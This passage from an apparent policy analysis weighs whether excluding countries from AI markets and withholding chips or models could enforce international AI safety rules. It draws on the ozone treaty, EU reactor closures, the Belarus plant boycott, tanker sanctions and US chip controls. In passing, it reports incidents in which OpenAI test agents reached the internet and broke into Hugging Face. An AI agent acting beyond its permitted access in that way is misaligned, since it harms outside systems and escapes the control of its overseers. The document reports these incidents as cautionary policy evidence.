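The standard would also have to cover testing and internal use, where the OpenAI accidents happened, as well as products for sale. Threatening a country's exports would be less likely to make it accept rules for that work, because the rules would restrict the research its government may value most.

### Competition in laxity among the members

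Exclusion could also reduce risk even if no holdout changes its policy, by keeping members from undercutting one another. Harack lists a regulatory "race to the bottom" among the problems that call for international rules. Each government may want strict rules but fear that developers will move to countries with looser ones.

Take two countries, each with an AI industry worth 10 a year. Strict rules cost a country 2. If only one country is lax, developers worth 4 move there from the other. Each lax country also causes accidents that cost both countries 2.5. With these invented figures, a country's yearly result is:

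| | Other country is strict | Other country is lax |
|---|---|---|
| This country is strict | 8 | 1.5 |
| This country is lax | 11.5 | 5 |

Each country does better by being lax, whatever the other does. Both are therefore lax and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both were strict. Suppose a lax country loses its certificate, and with it sales to the other country worth 6. A country that is lax while the other is strict then gets only 5.5, so if both are strict, neither has a reason to change.

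Here exclusion helps prevent accidents that an import ban could not stop, because it keeps the rules strict in the places where members' own developers train and test their models. It can do this even if no outsider joins. It also involves influencing governments that already want to regulate, which is much easier than coercing one that doesn't.

The members would have to trust one another's enforcement, since a country could keep a strict law and quietly stop applying it. Trager and colleagues suggest that inspections by the international body would help, because the same inspectors would apply similar standards in every country that used them. But the countries with the leading developers are the least likely to let the inspectors in, for fear of losing technical secrets.

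Common rules also do nothing about competition with countries outside the group. A member can stop an uncertified rival from selling in its market, but not from selling elsewhere or supplying the rival's own army. If that rival pulled ahead, developers in the member countries would ask for looser rules, and their governments could agree to relax the common standard without anyone losing a certificate.

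## Results of exclusion against other cross-border dangers

Governments have used trade and market access against several dangers that would have reached them whatever they imported. Refusing the product gave them little direct protection, so these measures could help only by changing what others did. Many countries gave up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and three countries closed dangerous reactors. But a Belarusian nuclear plant still runs near Lithuania's capital, and tankers with doubtful insurance still pass European coasts.

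### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that only banned foreign refrigerators would still have suffered extra skin cancer and eye disease from CFCs released abroad.

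In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. They later agreed to stop both by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay out, under rules set out in *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme). The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the treaty's members applied them.

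| What the rule covers | What members did about trade with outsiders |
|---|---|
| The main CFCs and related chemicals | Banned imports from 1990 and exports from 1993 |
| Products that contain them, such as refrigerators | Agreed a list in force from May 1992, with import bans due within a year |
| Products made with them that no longer contain them, such as circuit boards | Decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible |
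| Technology for making or using them | Promised to discourage exports |

A country outside the treaty can escape the bans if the members find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has supplied data showing this, so the bans penalize conduct rather than failure to sign.

The treaty's accounting rules put pressure on outsiders too. Each member has a limit on its consumption, which the treaty defines as:

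consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 would count 80 tonnes as its own consumption. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to outsiders, so it had to count all 100 tonnes if the 20 went to an outsider. This gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

The rule that members abandoned is the one that most resembles the supply-chain rule in the AI proposal. The treaty's technical experts reported that a laboratory could sometimes find traces of CFCs in a finished product, but at great expense. When a factory had used CFCs to clean electronics, no trace remained. The experts concluded that the cost of detection would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer.

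#### Why countries joined

The trade ban alone did not bring every country into the treaty. According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the 1990 London meeting. Those that did were mostly small users of CFCs. Ghana, Fiji and Guatemala joined in 1989, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. India and China, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, said they would join only if richer countries helped to pay.

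At the London meeting, members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million for the accession of India and China, then just over $1 billion for the next six years. Membership grew quickly, and by September 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The 24 countries outside it had only about 2 per cent of the world's people. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal ratification to 2009.

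South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban mattered. Its factories made 36 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost much more than any help from the fund would cover. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. It joined the treaty in 1992.

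A year later, members dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs, which would have included much of Korea's electronics. Korea had therefore responded partly to a threat that members turned out to be unable to carry out. A government that must decide before the rules are final may respond to the harshest version of them. AI exporters might do the same, although they would have less to fear after the first failed attempt to trace a model through a supply chain.

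Korea had other reasons to join. It could claim ten more years to comply than rich countries had, and the multinational companies that made and used CFCs were already moving to other technologies. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the trade ban and the fund. It suggests that the fund worked first, by bringing in India and China, and that the ban worked afterward because so few markets remained outside that almost every other country was better off joining. This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's model of trade threats, in which membership has a tipping point. The fund would have raised membership past that point.

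#### Cheap substitutes

Complying also cost much less than industry had predicted. In 1987, American companies sold more than $500 million of CFCs, and installed equipment worth $128 billion depended on them. Manufacturers insisted that they had no affordable alternative, though DuPont, the main American producer, had announced in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

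Many CFC users needed no substitute chemical. In 1989 DuPont expected 32 per cent of former CFC use to move to alternatives such as water or compressed air by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised that forecast to 49 per cent. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

A country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, but it is not yet clear whether a country can give up dangerous AI development and still have the most capable AI. A cheap way to keep AI agents under control would help an AI treaty in roughly the way that CFC substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol. Without one, governments would be asking one another to accept a real loss, and the Protocol is weak evidence that a trade ban can persuade them to do so.

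Joining the treaty did not require every country to cut consumption immediately, either. Between 1986 and 1994, the European Union reduced its consumption of the main CFCs and related chemicals by 88 per cent, and the United States eliminated nearly all of its own. Over the same period, consumption rose by 95 per cent in China and 193 per cent in India. Both countries were members by 1992 and were using their extra ten years. That delay did limited damage because ozone loss builds up gradually, but a ten-year exemption for a country with a leading AI developer could cover the whole period in which a loss of control was most likely.

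#### The illicit CFC-11 from eastern China

Production of CFCs for ordinary uses should have stopped everywhere by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. They combined frequent air samples from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of how winds carry gases to work out which regions the gas had come from. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They thought new production was the likely cause.

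Customs officers would have had little chance of finding the gas, because manufacturers were using it in China to make insulating foam. The ban on trade with non-members did not apply, since China was a member. Publicity followed by enforcement inside China worked, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that China has phased out another major CFC.

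Customs controls remain patchy. *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025), from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, found that only 25 countries had a fully electronic licensing system for these chemicals that was connected to customs clearance. Only about a quarter of the licensing systems covered goods in transit.

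Even a treaty with universal membership needed a way to detect violations that involved no cross-border trade. The atmosphere carried the gas to instruments in Korea and Japan, so detecting it there required no one's permission. An AI model that a developer runs on its own computers releases nothing that can be detected abroad in this way. Other countries may notice a large data centre, but not what its operator is running.

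The treaty also has a gap, like the uncertain position of internal use under the EU's AI Act. Its limits do not cover chemicals that a factory uses as raw material for other products. This exemption seemed harmless because nobody was supposed to release the material, much as OpenAI did not intend its test agents to reach the internet. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent would escape, and projects 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century if nothing changes, about seven times as much. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the study, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, reports that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11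 years.

### Reactor closures as a condition of joining the European Union

When Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria applied to join the European Union, they had eight Soviet-designed reactors between them that existing members considered unsafe. Lithuania's two, at Ignalina, belonged to the same family as the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. The other six, at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and Bohunice in Slovakia, were an early type of pressurised-water reactor.

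The EU made closing the reactors a condition of membership for Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia. All three agreed in their accession agreements to close the "non-upgradeable" reactors early, according to World Nuclear News' *EU advised to take stock of decommissioning contributions*. Bulgaria shut two of its four in 2002 and the other two in 2006, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *European report criticises progress in decommissioning Soviet-era reactors*. Lithuania shut its first in 2004 and its second at the end of 2009. Slovakia had shut both of its reactors by then.

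Most of these reactors would have closed eventually because of their age, but Lithuania is very unlikely to have closed Ignalina when it did without the EU's demand. The plant supplied more than two-thirds of the country's electricity. In a referendum in October 2008, a large majority of those who voted wanted to keep it running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government still closed the plant on schedule.

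Russia offers a rough comparison. It had no prospect of EU membership to lose, and it kept running reactors of the same family near St Petersburg for years after Ignalina closed. Russia also had more money and expertise for upgrading them, so the difference is not due to the EU alone.

Lithuania closed its last reactor more than five years after it joined the EU. An applicant usually has less reason to keep a promise once it has been admitted, but Lithuania had accepted the closure date in its accession treaty, which EU courts could enforce. It also continued to receive EU money. This suggests that the terms of entry to an AI regime should include any later obligations, and that members should still have something to lose if they break them.

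The EU paid much of the bill. By the end of 2010 it had committed €2.85 billion to the three countries' decommissioning programmes, according to Elektor's *Auditors criticise decommissioning of nuclear reactors in Eastern Europe*. Agence Europe's *Worrying financing delays and deficits in projects to dismantle nuclear power stations* reports an estimate that the total bill will be at least €5.7 billion, and possibly €11.4 billion.

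The money was less effective at getting the sites cleaned up. The European Court of Auditors (2016), which checks how the EU spends its budget, found that the funding had not given the three countries the right incentives to finish on time and at reasonable cost. Important projects were late, and the hardest work, in the radioactive parts of the plants, had not begun. The EU had got the reactors shut down, which was easy to verify because everyone connected to the grid can tell when a large reactor stops supplying it. Dismantling takes decades, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is justified.

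An AI regime could ask for a similarly clear step, such as closing a particular data centre. An order to stop using a particular model would be harder to check, because the developer could copy the files and run them elsewhere, which was impossible with the Ignalina plant.

The biggest difference is the size of the reward. EU membership brought access to a vast market, subsidies, the right to work abroad and a place in the institutions that write the rules. Access to foreign AI products and customers would be worth much less to most governments. The EU was also dealing with three small countries that wanted to join, and it had no comparable offer for a great power that didn't want to.

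### Lithuania's boycott of the Astravets nuclear plant

In 2013, soon after Lithuania closed Ignalina, Belarus started building the Astravets nuclear plant just across the border, about 50 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, Vilnius. The project used Russian finance and reactors from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. In its *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs on Astravets Nuclear Power Plant*, Lithuania's foreign ministry complained of repeated accidents during construction and a regulator without enough expertise, and demanded that work stop.

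On 20 April 2017, Lithuania's parliament passed a law against buying electricity from unsafe nuclear plants in other countries. The foreign minister, Linas Linkevičius, said that this law and the attitude of neighbouring countries undermined the economic case for Belarus's nuclear plant, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Linas Linkevičius*. By August 2020, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Ukraine had also said that they would not buy the plant's electricity. Lithuania's energy minister estimated that the boycott would cost Belarus hundreds of millions of euros a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Lithuanian energy minister says Belarus will lose hundreds of millions of euros* (2020). His government was promoting the boycott, so the estimate may be too high.

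Lithuania carried out its threat promptly. Prime Press' *Lithuania locks out Belarus’ commercial electricity* reports that the Lithuanian grid operator saw the plant start generating at 11:06 one morning and had set the capacity for commercial imports from Belarus to zero by 11:38.

The plant kept running. Belarus had both reactors in commercial operation by the end of 2023.

Part of the reason is that Belarusian electricity still got through the boycott. In 2021 the Baltic states had still not all agreed to block it, according to LRT (2021), Lithuania's public broadcaster. Their grids also remained connected to Belarus's, and electricity spreads over all connected lines regardless of who bought it. In bne IntelliNews' *Will the Belarus NPP become the elephant in the room for Lithuania*, Arvydas Sekmokas, a former Lithuanian energy minister, complained that Belarus was still making money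 from the trade. The Baltic states ended this in February 2025, when they disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grid.

A complete boycott from the start would probably not have closed the plant either, because most of the cost of nuclear power comes before the first day of operation. Consider a hypothetical plant that would earn €500 million a year with exports and €300 million without, and costs €150 million a year to run. Losing the exports might persuade investors not to build it, but once it is built, the owner still gains €150 million a year by running it. The Lithuanian law came more than three years after construction had started. Belarus could also use the electricity at home in place of Russian gas, and Russia had political reasons to finish the project.

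A trained AI model has similar economics, because running it costs far less than training it. If other countries threaten exclusion only after they learn what a model can do, the developer has already paid for it and can still use it internally. A threat can influence the decision to train only if it comes before that decision and seems likely to last.

Lithuania relied on measures other than the boycott for protection. It increased its stocks of potassium iodide, which limits the thyroid's uptake of radioactive iodine after an accident, according to *The Baltic States and the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Astravyets*, an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs. It also agreed with Belarus in June 2020 on monitoring and reporting problems at the plant, and pressed for further EU scrutiny. European nuclear regulators had reviewed the plant's safety and recommended improvements,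 and planned to check how Belarus followed up. If any outside measure made an accident less likely, it was more probably this review than the boycott. The review needed Belarus's cooperation, which a country under heavier pressure might have refused.

### Tankers that Western ports turn away

Since December 2022 the EU has banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude oil. The EU and the G7 countries let their companies ship and insure Russian oil bound for other countries only if it sells at or below a set price. Russia's exporters responded by moving much of the trade to a group of tankers known as the shadow fleet. Many of these tankers are old, and they have obscure owners, frequent changes of flag and insurance that coastal countries often can't verify.

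The EU then began listing individual ships, which may not enter its ports or use its companies' services. The list had 342 ships in May 2025 and 557 in October 2025, and in February 2026 the European Commission proposed expanding it to 640.

A tanker on the EU's sanctions list can't unload in Rotterdam, but it can still pass Denmark on its way from Russia's Baltic ports to India. International law gives ships a right of passage that coastal countries can restrict only in limited circumstances. In January 2025 the tanker *Eventin*, carrying about 99,000 tonnes of Russian oil to Egypt, lost power off the German island of Rügen. Tugs secured it before any oil escaped. No German company had bought the oil, so a spill would have been a case of spillover without trade. The EU put the ship on its list the following month.

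Listed ships still come near the coast. Estonia detained a tanker called *Kiwala* in April 2025 and later released it. In late September, French forces boarded the same ship, by then called *Boracay*, off western France, and it sailed again within days. In January 2026, French forces boarded another tanker, the *Grinch*, on its way from Murmansk, Russia.

Courts may be unable to help even after damage has occurred. Finland seized the ship *Eagle S* after an undersea power cable to Estonia broke in December 2024, and prosecuted three of the ship's officers for dragging its anchor across the cable. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage happened outside its territorial waters.

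Insurance matters because a large spill can cost far more than a one-ship company owns. Norwegian authorities found that the firm Ro Marine had been issuing insurance papers without a licence, and journalists connected it to ships in the Russian trade. Several countries around the Baltic now ask passing tankers for proof of insurance. Sweden has done so since July 2025, including for ships that do not call at a Swedish port. Governments can use the answers to decide which ships to watch, but collecting them does not provide money to pay for a spill.

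These measures were meant to reduce Russia's income from oil, not to prevent spills, but they show how exclusion can make a cross-border danger worse. Inspectors lose the chance to examine a foreign tanker if it never enters port. Western insurers also used to require certain standards of maintenance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two-thirds of the voyages past a coast move to ships three times as likely to have a spill. The expected number of spills becomes ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 3 = 2.33 times what it was, although the coastal country imports nothing from any of these ships. Nobody can say how many voyages would have moved to worse ships without the sanctions, since Russia also wanted a fleet beyond Western control.

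AI developers could respond in the same way. A developer that loses its Western customers has less reason to answer Western regulators' questions, let outsiders test its models or report an accident. It might also move to cloud companies and investors that demand less of it. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI eventually reported it by email, which an excluded developer might never have done.

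### Evidence from many treaties

Four cases are too few to show how often enforcement works. The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The review team looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and found 224. The studies measured outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, so the team converted the results to a common statistical scale and combined them. They then tested whether treaties with particular features had larger effects.

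Most treaties did not produce their intended effects; the exceptions were those on trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit overall, and some may have done harm.

Within those five weaker fields, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This suggests that an AI regime relying on auditors may achieve little by finding and publishing a government's failures unless a penalty follows. Treaties negotiated in larger groups also seemed to have smaller effects, possibly because negotiators weaken the terms until everyone can accept them.

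The review does not show that trade penalties make safety treaties work. The trade and finance treaties it covered mostly had economic aims, such as increasing trade, and a country that wants access to its partner's market has a direct reason to keep its own open. Poirier and Hoffman also use "enforcement" to mean measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. These punish members for breaking their promises, while the hard problem for AI is how to deal with a country that makes no promises in the first place.

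The association also cannot show that enforcement caused the better results. As *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* notes, nobody assigns treaty commitments to countries at random. For example, ten countries might already plan to cut a pollutant by 30 per cent while ten others plan to do nothing. The first ten would accept a treaty with penalties because they expect to comply, and the others would sign only a treaty without penalties. A researcher who compared the two treaties would find a 30 per cent cut under the first and no cut under the second, even though the penalties had changed nothing. Good studies try to correct for such differences, but a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

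The Montreal Protocol shows why the averages should not be read too literally. It was effective, although the review's findings suggest that an environmental treaty negotiated among many countries through the UN would not be.

### What the successes had in common

The table compares the four cases on conditions that would help exclusion to work.

| | Ozone treaty | Reactor closures | Astravets boycott | Tanker bans |
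|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize for complying | Yes, for exporters | Yes, EU membership | No | No |
| Cheap compliance | Yes, once substitutes appeared | No, but the EU shared the cost | No, Belarus had already begun building | No |
| Visible violations | Partly, through air monitoring | Yes | Partly | Partly, since ships are visible but owners and insurers often are not |
| Few alternatives outside | Yes, after India and China joined | Yes, nothing comparable to the EU | No, Russia paid and Belarus used the power | No, other buyers, flags and insurers remained |
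| Result | Countries joined and CFC use fell sharply | All eight reactors closed | The plant runs | The tankers still pass |

Exclusion could work even when compliance was expensive. Lithuania lost its main source of electricity by closing Ignalina, but it complied because membership was worth more. Whether the target had other suppliers and buyers seems to have mattered more. Belarus had Russian finance and a home market, and the tankers had Asian buyers and other insurers, so each could carry on without the countries that had excluded them. Korea could have made its own CFCs but couldn't have replaced its American and European customers.

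Detecting a danger helped most when the country responsible had already agreed to comply. The Astravets plant operated openly, but knowing about it did not help Lithuania stop it. In China, where the government had already accepted the rules, measurements from abroad were enough to prompt a crackdown.

There are only four cases, and several conditions appear or disappear together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Payment is another such condition, since the countries that demanded change helped to fund it in both successes and in neither failure. China and India made money a condition of joining the ozone treaty, and Lithuania received money for closing Ignalina. Belarus would have had to abandon a plant it was already building, and Lithuania offered it nothing in return when it imposed its boycott.

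## Withholding chips and models from uncertified countries

Belarus could finish its reactors because Russia supplied the money and the equipment. A country that wants to train a frontier model has fewer potential suppliers, since only a handful of companies make the best chips. If those companies' governments block sales, the country may be unable to build a dangerous system even though it has no intention of regulating one. In the shielded-share model, withholding these inputs lowers r, the chance of a failure abroad, so it can reduce harm that an import ban would not. But it mostly delays development of such a system, and the delay may be short.

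### Why chips are the easiest input to control

AI developers need data, training methods, skilled people and computing power. Data and methods are easy to copy and people can move, but computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects that customs officers can count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to control chips, bases the case for regulating computing power on three properties: large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the number of operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

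The chip supply chain is also narrow. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. A few governments can therefore cut off most of the supply of advanced chips, whereas an import ban puts little pressure on a large country unless many big markets join it.

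Training takes longer with fewer chips. The table shows how long a run of 10^26 operations would take if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for the better chips of 2023.

| Chips | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |

A country limited to 1,000 chips would have a hundredth as many as a developer with 100,000. It could start the same training run, but the model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

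### How fast the barrier wears away

Better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. If the outsider has access to these improvements and its supply of chips stays the same, the barrier lasts for:

years = ln(size of the barrier) ÷ ln(yearly fall in computing needed)

The commonly cited figure for the yearly fall is threefold. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that used data from 2012 to 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put many AI tests on a single scale and found a faster fall, about sixfold according to Epoch AI's summary, though still broadly consistent with earlier work.

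MIRI's own estimate is 16-fold to 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly later developers match a capability someone else has already reached, which is close to an outsider's position.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | A tenfold barrier lasts | A hundredfold barrier lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
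| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The highest estimated rates of algorithmic progress are doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe the developers of these models used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the next developer to reach the same level look much more efficient by comparison.

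A country short of chips may make algorithmic progress more slowly than even the threefold rate. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending partly on investment in computing. Under that assumption, denying a country chips slows its research. Some improvements also help less at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.

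However, the outsider's stock of chips is unlikely to stay the same. If it doubled every year while the computing needed fell threefold, the barrier would shrink sixfold a year, and a hundredfold barrier would last 2.6 years instead of 4.2. AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right that this information could help its competitors, an outsider can't count on getting every improvement when the leader does.

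Suppose that a holdout able to train a certain kind of model would have a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that harms its neighbours. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is 18 per cent. If denial keeps the model out of reach for the first 4.2 years, the chance drops to 11 per cent; if the delay is 2.6 years, it drops to 14 per cent.

Other countries can gain more than this if they use the time to repair vulnerable software, stockpile vaccines or find better ways to control AI agents. If they do nothing, the holdout eventually poses the same yearly risk as before. Even a permanent lead over the holdout doesn't remove this risk, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous when other countries have better models.

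### What Anthropic disclosed about training

The barrier might also be lower than governments had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

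At the rate used above, 25,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in 116 days. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used for training, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 25,000 chips would cost about $780 million, which many governments could afford. A government would still need to find a seller, and if its methods were less efficient than Anthropic's, it might need several times as many operations.

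Kaplan's figures also show how much a model can improve after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. An outsider that obtained another developer's pretrained model might be able to improve it the same way without paying for pretraining.

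Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The lower threshold would cover more models, but it would also require finding and monitoring more data centres.

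In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure referred only to "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since would cut this to 10^26. He argued that the outcome depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. A chip ban has years of use left if they first appear in models that took 10^27 operations, but many outsiders already have enough chips if they appear at 10^25.

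### American chip controls on China

The United States has withheld AI inputs from China on a large scale, although its aim was to slow a rival rather than to make it regulate AI. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced machines.

Policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It later approved some sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. But on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful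 H200 AI chips*, 2026; see also Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In the autumn, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

#### Renting and smuggling

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, then issued a rule against this. BIS (2026) acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs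 China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen that happen before.

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres in any country that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out these terms. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so the rule's effect on Chinese developers is not yet visible.

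Withholding chips and models might perversely make AI training harder for American officials to monitor. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may move their training to China and run the finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A cloud company in Malaysia can at least see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. American officials would lose this source of information if the training moved to Chinese data centres.

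Smugglers also bring chips into China. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in eight weeks.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, this is about a million chips. One in 40 would be enough for the 116-day run described above. The estimate is uncertain, and owners have spread the chips among many sites and uses. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the controls have not kept China below the level at which Anthropic trains most of its models.

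China also makes its own AI chips, notably Huawei's Ascend series. Restrictions on chipmaking machines matter more here than those on finished chips, because a country that can mass-produce good chips no longer needs to smuggle them.

#### The gap between American and Chinese models

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate by Emberson that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues put the lead at around six months in late 2025. This is a small gap after four years of controls, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them. China might have caught up entirely, or the gap might be about the same.

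The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. Gomes cites Epoch AI data that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. If China's largest training runs were likewise a fifth the size of American ones, China would need about a year and a half to make up the difference at a threefold annual rate, or 11 months at a sixfold rate. Chinese developers may be putting a larger share of their chips into a few big runs, using chips that the data miss, or learning from published methods and from the answers of American models.

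OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A Chinese developer with the average lag of seven months would have models of similar ability by about February 2027, which is not long to prepare for a new danger.

### Models that people copy, steal or run

Members of a certification regime could also withhold finished models. The United States already restricted one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model's vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official's complaint was about an American developer, whereas a certification regime would base its restrictions on how well the importing country regulates AI.

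A developer can refuse foreign customers as long as it keeps the weights on its own computers. This deprives an uncertified country of help with hacking or biology, and of a tool for its own AI research. But export controls no longer work on a model once its weights have been published or stolen. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without owning any of the chips used to train it.

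Running a trained model takes very little computing power compared with training it. DeepSeek's R1 needs about 74 billion operations to produce one token, or about two for each parameter in use. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, enough to produce 44 trillion tokens. A person generating a million tokens a day would take about 120,000 years to produce that many. Training R1 would take 1,000 chips about three months, but one server with eight large chips can run it.

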